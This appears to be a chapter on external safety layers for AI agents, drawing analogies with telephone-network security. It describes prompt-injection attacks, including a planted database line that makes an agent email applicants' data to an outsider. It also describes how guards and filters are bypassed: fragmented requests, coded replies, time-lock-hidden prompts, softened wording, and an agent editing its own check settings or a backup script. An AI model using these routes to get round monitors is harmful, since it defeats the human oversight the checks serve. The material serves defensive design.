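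| Clause in Microsoft's draft | What ordinary code could enforce | What would still depend on training |
|---|---|---|
| Accept shutdown | The harness ends the session without consulting the model | Doing nothing beforehand to make shutdown harder |
| Hide no actions from auditors | The harness keeps its own log of tool calls | Giving a true account of why it acted |
| Stop at an agreed condition | A limit on time, steps or spending | Recognising a condition in words, such as "until the draft is good enough" |
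| Work with minimal privileges | A list of the tools and folders open to the agent | Asking for no more access than the task needs |
| Disclose lasting operations before running them | A confirmation prompt before certain named operations | Describing the operation accurately to the user |
| Give text from websites no authority | A confirmation prompt for any payment after the agent has read a web page | Ignoring an instruction planted in the page |

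A company that deploys the model could itself install most of the measures in the middle column. How useful they are depends on how much damage is still possible when the training fails and only the code works. For shutdown, that may be fairly little, as long as the model cannot start copies of itself elsewhere. For planted instructions, it could be a great deal, because the agent might misuse any access it legitimately has through actions that are all on the approved list.

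## Placing the checkpoint where nothing can go round it

A spending limit protects an account only if every payment passes through the script that applies it. Computer security has had a standard for this kind of check since the early 1970s, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. It needed to stop legitimate users from reading files above their clearance. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out an expert panel's answer, the reference monitor. It checks every attempt by a program to use a file, a device or another program against a list of what that program's user may do.

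### The reference monitor

The mechanism must be tamper-proof, run on every attempt, and be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. If it were too large for that, nobody could know whether it met the first two requirements.

The check must run on every attempt. If some programs are exempt, Anderson counts them as part of the security apparatus, so they also have to be tamper-proof and small enough to verify. One computer of the time failed this test. Its hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but a program that needed to read or write data had to call the operating system, most of which ran with the memory check suspended. That made the operating system part of the security apparatus, and its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to verify.

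Hiring people to attack the system does not solve this problem. If they find a flaw, the owner can fix it, but if they find nothing, Anderson concludes only that the system's security is unknown.

The panel also doubted that anyone could secure a finished system by adding protection afterwards. This objection applies to the system that carries out the actions, which in an AI product means the harness and the machine it runs on. A developer can design both around the check from the start, even if another company trained the model. The objection therefore does not rule out an outside layer, even though developers usually add one to a model that already exists.

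### The switch and the harness against the standard

Freephone lookups met the requirement to run every time, because the call could not be routed without them. But a call that should have been barred could go through if the switch failed to send the query, so by Anderson's reasoning the software of every switch with the trigger was part of the security apparatus. Even the No. 1 ESS program, which predated triggers, was probably too long for anyone to verify completely.

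Anderson thought that an ordinary commercial computer could be made reasonably secure if its users could only submit queries and could not do general programming on it. A telephone caller was in much the same position as those users. A coding agent that writes and runs its own programs is in the position of the general programmer, whom the panel considered the hard case.

The guard in an AI system is itself a learned model, so a developer cannot verify it as they might be able to verify a twenty-line script. They can, however, verify the code that submits each action to the guard and enforces its decision. An assessor would then know that the guard had checked every action, although even a well-placed guard can be deceived.

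The telephone network's own bypasses show how a check can fail these requirements in practice, and each has a close counterpart in AI.

### Instructions in the same channel as speech

Telephone exchanges used to send each other instructions as audible tones, over the same circuits that carried speech. The equipment responded to the right tones regardless of who produced them. Some callers learned to play them down the line, took control of the connection and made calls without paying. In the 1970s, an international standard, Signalling System No. 6, moved these instructions to a channel separate from speech.

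Callers still dialed with tones in the voice channel. This was much less dangerous, because the local switch treated those tones as a request to reach a number, not as commands from another exchange.

Language models still have the older problem. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, traces it to applications joining the user's instructions and untrusted text, such as emails and web pages, into a single stream of text. If someone sends an AI assistant an email that tells it to forward all the user's mail to a stranger, the assistant may obey. Willison named this prompt injection, and he knows of no reliable way to make a model follow instructions in one part of its input while safely treating another part as data.

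Developers have tried to mark the boundary within the single stream by putting special markers around untrusted text, repeating the user's request after it, or training the model to give such text less authority. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, point out that these methods generally rely on the model's learned behaviour and so give no hard guarantee. A filter that looks for planted instructions has the same weakness. Willison considers even a 99 per cent detection rate a failure in security, because an attacker will look for the 1 per cent of attacks that get through. That standard is fair when attempts take little effort and one success does serious harm, though a filter can still be worth having against careless attacks.

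### A changed address in the profile

Moving the instructions to their own channel kept callers out, but it did little to stop anyone who had access to that channel. Burney and van der Lecq (2021), in *Signaling Security*, write that the later standard, Signalling System No. 7, dates from an era when security "was not a primary concern". At that time, only fixed-line operators could reach the signalling network. It has since opened up, and intruders can buy access.

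The security company Positive Technologies tested mobile operators' networks in Europe and the Middle East from 2015 to 2017 and reported the results in *SS7 Vulnerabilities and Attack Exposure Report* (2018). The company sells protection for these networks, so it has an interest in finding them weak, but it tested real operators' networks.

A roaming subscriber's profile contains the address to which the visited switch sends its queries. Testers with signalling access could change that address, or remove the entry so that the switch sent no queries. They could also change the default handling so that a call went ahead when the billing computer was unavailable, when it should have ended. None of this required breaking into the switch or the control point, both of which worked as designed. On networks where operators had installed filters for signalling messages, 60 per cent of the attempts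 to alter or delete profile data still succeeded.

Anyone who can write to an AI system's settings file can also replace its checks, for instance by pointing the harness to a script that approves everything. The original script may be correct and intact, but it no longer runs. The change may come from an attacker, the agent itself or a program the agent has installed.

The remedy is to keep the settings, the scripts and the data they use where the operating system prevents the agent's account from writing. Somebody still needs permission to change them, and who that should be depends on who owns the layer.

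### Calls that never met the layer

Many callers eventually bypassed the Intelligent Network without attacking it. Internet calling programs turn speech into data packets, which the internet delivers without identifying them as a call. No switch compares a dialled number with its triggers, so no control point receives a query.

David Isenberg, then a researcher at AT&T, made the case for this kind of network in a 1997 essay, *Rise of the Stupid Network*. He argued that telephone companies had designed the Intelligent Network for scarce capacity and traffic that was mostly speech. Once capacity was plentiful, the network only had to deliver data, and services could run on the devices at its edges. Anyone could then invent a service without waiting for a telephone company to support it. In his view, logic in the middle of the network would mostly get in the way, because it depended on assumptions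 about what people were sending.

Isenberg was largely right about services that people want. Safety rules are different because they may restrict the person at the edge of the network. People can install a program to stop their own phones from calling premium numbers, but anyone who wants to call a forbidden number will choose a program without the restriction.

Open weights put AI users in the same position. Some developers let anyone download a model's weights, and whoever runs the model then also chooses the harness. The download includes the model's trained refusals, which the new owner can weaken by retraining, but not the filters on the developer's servers. The developer cannot change this by moving the checkpoint within its own product.

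A check can still provide some protection if it is placed where the effect happens. A bank, for example, can apply a transfer limit to every payment request it receives, whichever model or harness produced it. The attacker can't avoid the limit because they need the bank to move the money. This approach can't stop dangerous instructions that a person reads on their own computer, because the text reaches the reader without passing through another institution.

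### Who can skip each checkpoint

A company that controls its own deployment can put a check in several places. One is the tool gateway, a separate server that holds the passwords or keys for outside services and forwards the agent's requests to those services.

| Position | What it can check | Who or what can skip it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Nothing by itself; the model has to apply the instruction | The model, at any step, and anyone whose text misleads it |
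| Harness | Each tool call before it runs | A program that the agent has started; anyone who edits the settings or uses another harness |
| Tool gateway | Each request to the services behind it | An agent that has its own key to a service; any action on the local machine |
| Operating system | Each attempt by a confined program to open a file or a network connection | An administrator; any program that runs outside the confined area |
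| Model provider's server | Text entering and leaving the hosted model | Anyone who runs the weights elsewhere; a program that continues on the user's machine |

Suppose the agent writes a program called `tidy.py` that deletes the folder, then asks the harness to run it. A check in the harness receives a command that contains no deletion. The provider's server may have received the program's text earlier, but a check there would have had to infer what the program did. The operating system receives the actual attempt to delete the folder and can refuse it, because the program's account has no permission to change anything there. For files on a single machine, the operating system therefore comes closest to the exact monitor that Amer and colleagues describe.

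But the operating system has no information about why the agent wants to delete the folder or whether the user agreed. The harness has the conversation and can prompt the user. File permissions therefore suit folders that the agent should never touch, and the harness suits deletions that are acceptable only in some circumstances. A gateway suits payments and email, provided the agent has no other key or route to those services.

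Checks in the harness, the gateway and the operating system can limit the damage from a planted instruction, but none of them stops the instruction from reaching the model that chooses the next step.

### CaMeL: two models and an interpreter

In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed CaMeL ("Capabilities for Machine Learning"), a design that gives instructions and untrusted data separate channels, much as the telephone companies did. CaMeL is unrelated to CAMEL, the telephone standard for roaming subscribers.

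CaMeL builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to use two models. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and the meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name.

1. A privileged model reads the user's request, but never the notes. It writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of the language Python: find the notes, extract the address and the document's name, fetch the document and send it.
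2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the plan needs something from the notes, the interpreter passes them to a quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return a value, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter attaches tags to each value, recording where it came from and who may read it. Any value derived from another inherits its tags.
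5. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code examines the call and the tags, then allows or denies it.

Someone might plant an instruction in the notes to email the company's accounts to a stranger, but the plan has no step for doing so, and the quarantined model cannot add one. That model can still be tricked into returning the stranger's address as Bob's, which Willison's original proposal did not prevent. CaMeL tags the address as coming from the notes, so the policy can refuse to send the document or ask the user to approve the address.

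CaMeL is close to a reference monitor, because all planned tool calls go through its interpreter and the policy is short enough to read. However, it treats the user's request as fully trusted. It does not defend against a user who asks for something harmful, or against a privileged model that misinterprets the request and plans to delete the wrong folder, unless a policy forbids that step.

### Gaps at the edges of CaMeL

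*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes ways to leak private data despite the tags. One works because CaMeL marks a variable as secret only if a step that depends on a secret changes it. A program can skip such a step when a bank balance is high. The variable then keeps its old value, which reveals that the balance is high, but CaMeL still treats the variable as public. Another leak comes from a loop that reruns failed plans and is outside the part of the system that tracks data. Whether the policy blocked an attempt reveals one bit, so an attacker who can repeat this often enough can extract the whole secret.

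Garby and colleagues built their own harness, with computer-checked proofs of its security properties. On a set of banking tasks, it resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs. Both failures came from a model-generated plan that explicitly declared some untrusted data to be trustworthy. The design permits such declarations, so the proofs still held.

Systems with several agents have a different gap. Peters-Gill and colleagues gave CaMeL to each of three agents and asked them to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. One agent read the applicants' database, a second wrote the summary, and a third sent it. The researchers had planted a line in the database asking for a copy to go to an outside address. The first two agents correctly treated the line as data. The second then put the summary into its message to the third, which treated the whole message as its user's instructions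 and emailed the applicants' details to the outside address.

This repeats the telephone companies' mistake at the connection between two agents, and the remedy is similar. Peters-Gill and colleagues split each message between agents into an instruction and a separate set of data, and their interpreter rejects any instruction that contains material from a tool.

They tested this on an extended version of AgentDojo, a widely used set of 97 everyday tasks with planted attacks. Across five models, attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent when each agent had its own CaMeL, and 0.0 per cent with the split messages. For GPT-4.1, the rates were 36.1, 0.5 and 0 per cent. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without these defences, but the researchers warn against drawing strong conclusions from this, because attackers who adapt their methods have had some success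 against every leading model in large trials.

### What the protection costs

Separating the channels makes agents less useful, though estimates of the loss vary widely. *SecureClaw* (2026), a paper on a competing defence, reports that CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks in an AgentDojo test but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, while SecureClaw completed 59. CaMeL had to be adapted for this comparison, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

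On another set of professional tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5. Splitting the messages lowered those two models' success rate by another 0.85 points. So the loss seems to shrink as models get better at writing plans.

However, those tests ran without any policies on tool calls, so only the plan was protected, and an attacker could still substitute the wrong address for Bob's. Garby and colleagues report that switching on the policy checks halved CaMeL's success on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Willison also worries about users, who have to write and maintain the policies and may start approving everything if the system asks them too often.

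A deeper difficulty is that the privileged model has to plan before the system has read the untrusted material. This works for paying a bill from a known file. But a checkout page may require the customer to log in first, and an agent that ignores every instruction on the page will not finish the purchase. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way. They wrote 60 tasks that all require this, and CaMeL's success rate dropped severely. Their comparison used GPT-4o, an older model. A newer one might do better, but it would still have to anticipate the contents of pages it could not read.

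Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, tried to solve this for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Their privileged model writes a plan with branches for different situations, such as a cookie notice appearing. The plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with fewer than 4 for AgentDojo tasks. The agents kept up to 57 per cent of the performance that leading models achieve without the protection. A malicious page cannot add a branch, but it can influence which existing one the agent takes. For example, an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice can get the agent to click on it.

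One advantage of having a complete plan in advance is that it can be checked against rules about the whole task. CaMeL's own policies are poorly suited to such rules because they judge one tool call at a time. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a program that checks every route through the plan before the first tool call. If the rule is that nobody may disconnect a computer from the network without approval, the program can reject a plan that lacks the approval step and show the privileged model which route broke the rule. It may also reject some safe plans because it simplifies loops.

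For now, CaMeL is best suited to an agent that does predictable work with untrusted documents, such as paying invoices. An agent that browses freely would lose much more of its usefulness under CaMeL, so its developer will probably have to rely more on limiting what the agent can access.

### Listing the paths

A designer or assessor can look for ways round a checkpoint before running any tests.

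1. Name the effect to prevent, such as the loss of a particular folder.
2. List every path by which the model's output could cause it. Include programs that the agent starts, messages to other agents, files that other software will run later, and changes to the check itself.
3. For each path, name the component that forces the action through a check. "The model normally asks first" does not count.
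4. Find out who can alter or replace that component, and whether anything is exempt from it.
5. Close any path that has no such component, or record it as unchecked.

For the folder, with the agent confined to an account that has no permission to change it, the list might look like this.

| Path to the deletion | Component that forces the check |
|---|---|
| The agent calls the deletion tool | Harness, which runs the script before the call |
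| The agent types a deletion command | Harness, with the operating system behind it |
| The agent runs a program it has written | Operating system, through the account's permissions |
| The agent asks a second agent to delete the folder | Operating system, but only if the second agent has the same restrictions |
| The agent edits the script or its settings | Operating system, if the agent's account cannot write to those files |
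| The agent changes a backup program that the user's account runs every night | None |

The backup program is easy to miss because nothing happens to the folder while the agent is working. The program runs that night with the user's own permissions, so the operating system allows the deletion. The designer can prevent this by also denying the agent write access to any file that a more privileged account will run.

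## Giving the layer enough to judge, and measuring its errors

Even if every path to the folder leads through a check, the check can make the wrong decision, often because it wasn't given the relevant fact. Telephone engineers rarely had this problem. For a freephone call, the few fields in the query, the airline's record and the time of day were enough to determine the answer. The fields also had fixed meanings, so 800-555-0199 was the airline's number no matter who dialled it or why.

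A harness can send a guard the whole text of a conversation, but the words do not settle the answer in the same way. "How many of these would be dangerous?" is a sensible question from a parent who has found an open bottle of tablets, but an alarming one from somebody who was raging about a flatmate twenty messages earlier. Sending more text helps only if it contains the missing fact, and some facts, such as whether the user really is a nurse, are nowhere in the conversation.

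### An upper limit on any guard's score

Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, works out how much a guard can achieve with a given amount of information. Suppose a company's assistant serves many customers and tells one of them, "Your delivery address is 12 Elm Street." A guard must decide whether the address came from this customer's record or leaked from another customer's. If both customers have ordinary addresses, the transcript reads the same either way, so even the best possible guard can only guess from the transcript alone.

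The limit applies to balanced accuracy, which is the average of two figures: the share of violations that the guard blocks and the share of permitted cases that it passes. Guessing scores 50 per cent. For any guard that receives a single transcript,

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ × TV.

TV is the total variation distance between the transcripts that leaks produce and those that clean runs produce. It is 0 when the two are statistically identical and 1 when they never overlap. A guard in effect picks a set of transcripts to pass. Its score is one half plus half the difference between a clean transcript's chance of being in that set and a leaking transcript's chance. TV is by definition the largest such difference, so no guard can score above one half plus half of TV, which is 75 per cent when TV is 0.5.

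Xu then tested nine language models as guards, ranging from a small Llama model to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, all now old. With indistinguishable leaks they scored about 50 per cent, as any guard would. In the easiest version, the leaked value was of the wrong kind, such as a blood group given as an address. A 20-line rule check scored perfectly there, but the models averaged 60.9 per cent. In a follow-up test, telling them to check whether the value suited the field raised their average from 58.9 to 83.8 per cent, so they had been able to spot the error but had mostly not looked for it.

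Instructions alone did not help with the indistinguishable leaks. Models given the customer's true stored address averaged 68.2 per cent, and those also given an explicit rule for comparing it scored 100 per cent. A designer should therefore give a guard the relevant record and tell it what to compare. In a case this simple, ordinary code could make the comparison instead.

### What to send

The harness can send a guard various parts of what happens, and each choice leaves a different gap.

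| What the guard receives | What it can catch | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| The request | A plainly harmful request, before the model replies | A request scattered in pieces through a long text |
| The reply | Harmful text, whatever prompted it | A coded reply that makes sense only beside the request |
| The whole exchange | A reply whose meaning depends on the request | Facts from outside the conversation |
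| The proposed action, with the policy and current state | A permitted tool used on the wrong record | Anything that the supplied state leaves out |
| The main model's activations | Signs of harm in the model's own processing | Requests that the main model itself does not register as harmful |

Anthropic found the gaps in the first two rows by paying people to attack its own guards. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stops Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An earlier version had one guard that checked requests and another that checked replies. Attackers got past the first by breaking a request into fragments, and past the second by having the model answer in coded language.

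Anthropic replaced its separate request and reply guards with a single guard that reads the request first, then repeatedly reads the reply so far alongside the request. Attackers had found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the old pair, and they found 2 in 226,000 attempts on the single guard. That is about half as many per attempt, although the two systems protected different Claude models. The single guard used 50 per cent more computation than the pair because a larger model now read every reply.

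### A cheap check on everything and a costly one on the rest

The final system gets most of that cost back by running the expensive guard only on suspicious exchanges. It works in four steps.

1. As Claude processes each token (a word or part of a word), it computes a long list of internal numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results, which gives a score for harm.
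2. The system keeps a running average of the score, so that one odd word does not set it off.
3. If the average stays below a threshold, the reply continues as normal. About 5.5 per cent of traffic goes over the threshold, and the system sends those exchanges to a second guard, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 trained for this job.
4. The system combines the two scores as 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × second guard, and refuses the exchange if the total is too high.

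Suppose positive scores point to harm and the cut-off is zero. If the probe gives +2 and the second guard gives −3, the weighted total is (0.55 × 2) − (0.45 × 3) = −0.25, and the exchange goes through. A negative score from the second guard can outweigh a positive score from the probe, but only if it is far enough below zero.

Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but a harmful exchange usually begins harmlessly. Training the probe to classify every token in such an exchange as harmful would teach it to flag ordinary openings. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave most weight in training to the tokens to which the probe assigned the highest probability of harm.

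The probe adds almost no computation because the main model has already processed the text. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that for an open model, Gemma 3 27B, a probe on all its layers needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate guard with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion, some 20,000 times as many. The whole system used about one fortieth as much computation as the single guard that read every exchange, and about one eighth as much as an intermediate version with a small text guard in place of the probe.

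Anthropic ran the final version on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025, in a shadow deployment, which normally means scoring exchanges without acting on the result. It flagged 0.05 per cent of them. Most of the fall from the 0.38 per cent that Anthropic reported for its first version in 2025 came before the probe was added. The same paper lists 0.073 per cent for the old pair of guards, 0.038 per cent for the single guard and 0.036 per cent for the intermediate version. The probe mainly reduced the computation the system needed, and the final version flags slightly more traffic than the two before it.

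Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts on the final system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which Anthropic defines as an attack that gets usefully detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions. No attack got such answers to all eight. This is the lowest rate of any version, but it is based on a single vulnerability. At the old pair's rate, the same number of attempts would have produced between three and four such attacks on average, and one or none about 12 per cent of the time by chance. The results are consistent with the final system being about as hard to break as the guard that used forty times as much compute, but are weak evidence that it is harder. Expert attackers outside the paid programme also broke the intermediate version on all the questions, with automated tools and a lot of work.

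### One million exchanges

At these rates, a million exchanges would divide up roughly as follows.

| Stage | Exchanges |
|---|---|
| Scored by the probe | 1,000,000 |
| Passed on the probe's score alone | 945,000 |
| Sent to the second guard | 55,000 |
| Passed after the second guard | 54,500 |
| Refused | 500 |

At the 2025 rate of 0.38 per cent, the system would have refused 3,800.

The 500 refusals may not all be false alarms, since some of those users may have wanted help with a weapon. The share of refusals that were mistakes depends on how many did, which is unknown. Suppose 20 of the million exchanges were dangerous and the system caught all of them. The other 480 refusals would be mistakes, so 96 per cent of refusals would be wrong even though only 0.048 per cent of harmless users met one. Those mistakes would probably not be spread evenly across users. Cunningham and colleagues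 found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text guards did, so a biologist could be refused more often than the average user.

The flag rate doesn't measure misses. A dangerous exchange that the probe scores low never reaches the second guard, so the first threshold limits what the whole system can catch. Checking a sample by hand would barely help. If 10 dangerous exchanges were hidden among the 945,000, a random sample of 10,000 would most likely contain none. Developers have to estimate misses from attacks they stage themselves, and the accuracy of that estimate depends on the attackers' skill.

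### How far the probe is outside the model

Anthropic can replace the probe without retraining Claude, so the probe counts as part of the outside layer. But it works only on the activations of the model it was trained with, so a new model needs a new probe. Whoever runs it also needs access to those activations, and a company that rents a model over the internet normally gets only text. In the telephone network, by contrast, the control point never needed to read the switch's memory, and one control point could serve switches from several manufacturers.

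The probe is also hard to replace with another text guard. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, a probe combined with a small text guard let fewer attacks through than two text guards combined, apparently because the probe and the text guard made less similar mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues chose the mixing weights on the same test data, which makes every combination look slightly better than it is. The probe is the check that uses the least compute in this system and is half of the best pair, but it depends on access that only the model's host can give, so the safety layer is only partly separate from the model.

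Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, argue for going further in this direction. They trained a small network, with about 0.16 per cent as many weights as the main model (12.6 million), to classify prompts from the last-layer activations of Llama 3.1 8B. Its F1 score, which combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was 99, 83 and 84 per cent on three sets of prompts. These scores are close to those of some guards with 7 billion weights, and the network ran in under a millisecond. They also see a security advantage, because an outside attacker can study a model's text but not its activations.

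That test used one model, and Khatri and colleagues left prompts written to deceive a model out of the set with the 99 per cent score. The test therefore shows that activations contain a usable signal about ordinary harmful requests, but not whether the signal remains usable under attack.

A developer could instead have a guard read the reasoning that many models write before they act. But the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out the steps.

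### Can a weaker filter judge for a stronger model?

A guard makes economic sense only if it costs much less to run than the model it protects. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that this lower cost is also its weakness. Their argument is about filters that have less time than the model, whereas the theorems of Amer and colleagues concern what a program can decide with unlimited time.

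It relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make and slow to open. In the standard version, the solver squares a number r t times, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by n, the product of two secret primes. For example, if r = 2, t = 10 and n = 77, ten squarings give 16. The puzzle's maker knows that 77 is 7 × 11 and can use a shortcut. The exponent is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1), or 60, so the answer is 2⁴, again 16. When n has several hundred digits and the puzzle requires billions of squarings, the shortcut still takes only a moment, while repeated squaring takes hours. Adding more computers does not help, because each squaring uses the result of the one before.

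In the proof, an attacker locks a harmful request inside such a puzzle and hides the puzzle in the seemingly random word choices of an innocent-looking prompt. The model has enough time to open the puzzle, but the filter does not. The filter cannot tell this prompt from an innocent one, so it must block both or pass both. The proof assumes that nobody can open the puzzle early without knowing the primes. Cryptographers widely believe this but have not proved it. A large quantum computer would break this type of puzzle, though other types exist.

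Ball and colleagues prove a second theorem about replies. It describes a model whose harmful replies a filter cannot tell from safe ones, even if the filter has more computing time than the model, because the harm emerges only after a very long computation in the world.

The main objection is that nobody has to deploy the model in the proof, which is specially constructed to search every prompt for a puzzle and obey what it finds. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that its behaviour may be contrived, but point out that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have led to real thefts. Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Lecture 18*, their notes on a lecture by Gluch, explain that the theorem does not show that any particular deployed model can be broken, or rule out a filter as strong as the model. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) goes beyond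 this by concluding that there will always be a way through whatever protections developers build.

The second theorem defines harm more narrowly than the word suggests. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that the filter receives the prompt and the reply, while the function that defines harm receives only the reply. The theorem therefore does not cover a reply that is harmful only because of who asked for it or why.

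The theorem's premise that a filter has less computation than the model is still realistic. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) describes this imbalance in ordinary products, where filters have to decide quickly while the model may reason at length. Quanta Magazine reports that researchers have used it to get forbidden requests past the filters of several commercial chatbots. The theorem is best read as a reason to expect such gaps wherever a filter has to interpret text with less computation than the model it protects. It doesn't undermine a 500-dollar transfer limit, because the script reads the amount and doesn't have to interpret the request.

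The theorem about prompts also assumes a filter without access to the model's internals, but a probe has that access. No theorem guarantees it, but a model that decodes a hidden request in order to obey it may well leave traces of the decoded request in its activations, where a probe could detect them with little computation.

### When the guard and the model miss the same requests

There is evidence against relying too heavily on that hope. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) worded each of 647 harmful requests in three ways, from blunt to indirect, with the same intent. The model Gemma 4 31B answered 12 of the blunt versions and 340 of the indirect ones. Karne then tested guards on those 340, with each guard set to flag 1 per cent of harmless prompts. Four text guards caught between 4 and 55 per cent, and three monitors that read activations caught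 between 21 and 24 per cent.

The activations suggest why. As the wording softened, the model's internal signal for harm weakened and the model became more likely to answer. A probe that reads this signal also becomes less effective. This undercuts the security advantage that Khatri and colleagues describe, because a user can lower the signal by phrasing a request less bluntly, without observing the signal.

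Adding guards helped less than one might expect. Of the 21 pairs among the seven guards, 15 missed the same requests more often than they would if their errors were independent. Karne also tried all seven together, with the thresholds tightened so that the group still flagged only 1 per cent of harmless prompts. Of the 344 requests that the model refused when worded bluntly but answered when worded more softly, the group let through 184, while the best single guard let through 153.

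These monitors judged requests before any reply existed. A guard that reads the whole exchange may catch requests it would otherwise miss, because the answer to a softly worded question may be explicit. That, along with the different attacks and probes, could explain why Cunningham and colleagues found a probe and a text guard complementary. Retraining on all three wordings also raised one guard's catch rate on the answered requests from 24 to 89 per cent. But its false alarms on harmless sentences containing alarming words, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process, rose from 0.4 to 9.4 per cent.

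### Judging actions against a written policy

A proposed action has named fields, so it is closer to a telephone query than a conversation is. *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents a large test of guards that judge such actions. Its guard receives the user's request, the proposed tool call, the policy, the visible state before the call, and a description of the tool.

To make a test case, the researchers start from a template such as "each transfer must not exceed a limit" and adapt it to a simulated business's tools. One model writes a request meant to break or respect the rule. A second model, the agent, receives the request without the policy and proposes tool calls. The researchers run the calls in a resettable copy of the environment, record what happens and label each call as compliant or violating. They keep a test case only if a program can definitively check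 compliance and a person approves the label. Every violation uses a permitted tool in a forbidden way, so a list of banned tools would catch none.

The resulting dataset, PolicyGym, covers ten kinds of rules. Its main test contains 535 episodes with a violation and 535 harmless ones, in scenarios similar to those used for training. A miss is an episode in which at least one violating call runs, and a false alarm is a harmless episode that the agent refuses or the guard blocks.

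| Who applies the policy | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (agent without the policy) | 98.50% | 0.00% |
| Agent, with the policy in its prompt | 14.77% | 8.79% |
| GPT-6-luna as guard | 16.64% | 15.14% |
| Clef-Flash as guard | 13.46% | 12.15% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as guard | 10.47% | 5.23% |
| Qwen3-14B as guard, before training | 19.63% | 3.55% |
| Qwen3-14B as guard, after training | 8.22% | 7.48% |

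The agent was Claude Sonnet 5. Putting the policy in its prompt prevented most violations, which favours the system prompt even though it lies inside the main model. GPT-6-luna, prompted as an outside guard, did worse on both measures, so moving a judgement out of the model does not by itself make it more accurate.

The trained guard has the fewest misses, after ten rounds in which an attacking model wrote new requests and the guard learned from labelled examples, including its own mistakes. Its lead over Haiku is less clear than it looks in the table, because each made 84 errors in total. The guard missed 44 violations and blocked 40 harmless episodes, while Haiku missed 56 and blocked 28. In a second test, with less familiar scenarios, the guard had both a lower miss rate (7.89 per cent against Haiku's 14.47) and a lower false-alarm rate (5.92 per cent against 6.58).

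Half of the test episodes contain a violation, a rate no real business would tolerate for long. Suppose instead that 100 out of 10,000 tasks would break the policy. At the rates in the table, the trained guard would miss about 8 of them and block about 740 harmless tasks. The guard can also mark a call as needing verification. Shang and colleagues calculated that blocking those calls too would lower the miss rate to 2.99 per cent and raise the false alarm rate to 12.52 per cent. The company would then prevent 5 more violations but block about 500 more harmless tasks. Whether that is worth it depends on how much harm a violation does, and a bank and a restaurant booking service would presumably choose differently.

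An external benchmark in the same paper shows that much of a guard's error can come from missing information. The trained guard missed 9.93 per cent of violations on the full set of cases, but 0.28 per cent on the cases where the supplied information was enough to decide the case. The untrained version missed 0.37 per cent of violations on those same cases. Shang and colleagues picked them out after the fact, so the exact figures should be treated with some caution, but the gap between the two sets is far larger than any improvement from training on that benchmark.

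Many of PolicyGym's rules, including its transfer limits, could also run as ordinary code, and the researchers had to write such code to label the cases. They intend the guard for policies that exist only as prose, and say that where complete rule checks exist, they can still be used. They did not compare the guard with such checks.

### Using both the agent and the guard

An obvious arrangement is to put the policy in the agent's prompt and also run the trained guard behind it. If their errors were independent, the share of threat episodes in which both failed would be

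0.1477 × 0.0822 ≈ 0.012,

or about 1.2 per cent. False alarms would go the other way, because either one can stop a harmless task: 1 − (0.9121 × 0.9252) ≈ 0.156, or nearly 16 per cent.

The 1.2 per cent figure is probably too optimistic, because some cases are hard for both the agent and the guard, for example when a clause is ambiguous or a decisive fact is missing. Suppose a tenth of the threat episodes are hard, and that in those the agent fails 90 per cent of the time and the guard 60 per cent. To keep their overall failure rates at 14.77 and 8.22 per cent, they must fail about 6.4 and 2.5 per cent of the time in the rest. Both then fail in about 5.5 per cent of all threat episodes, more than four times the rate expected if their errors were independent.

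The real figure could be higher still. The guard's 8.22 per cent comes from calls proposed by an agent that had never received the policy, and many of those calls were presumably blatant violations. An agent that knows the policy avoids the blatant violations and leaves the guard with the subtle ones. If the guard missed half of those, the joint rate would be 7.4 per cent. If it missed all of them, the rate would be 14.77 per cent, the same as with no guard. Karne's results on requests also show that guards are weakest on the cases that the model lets through.

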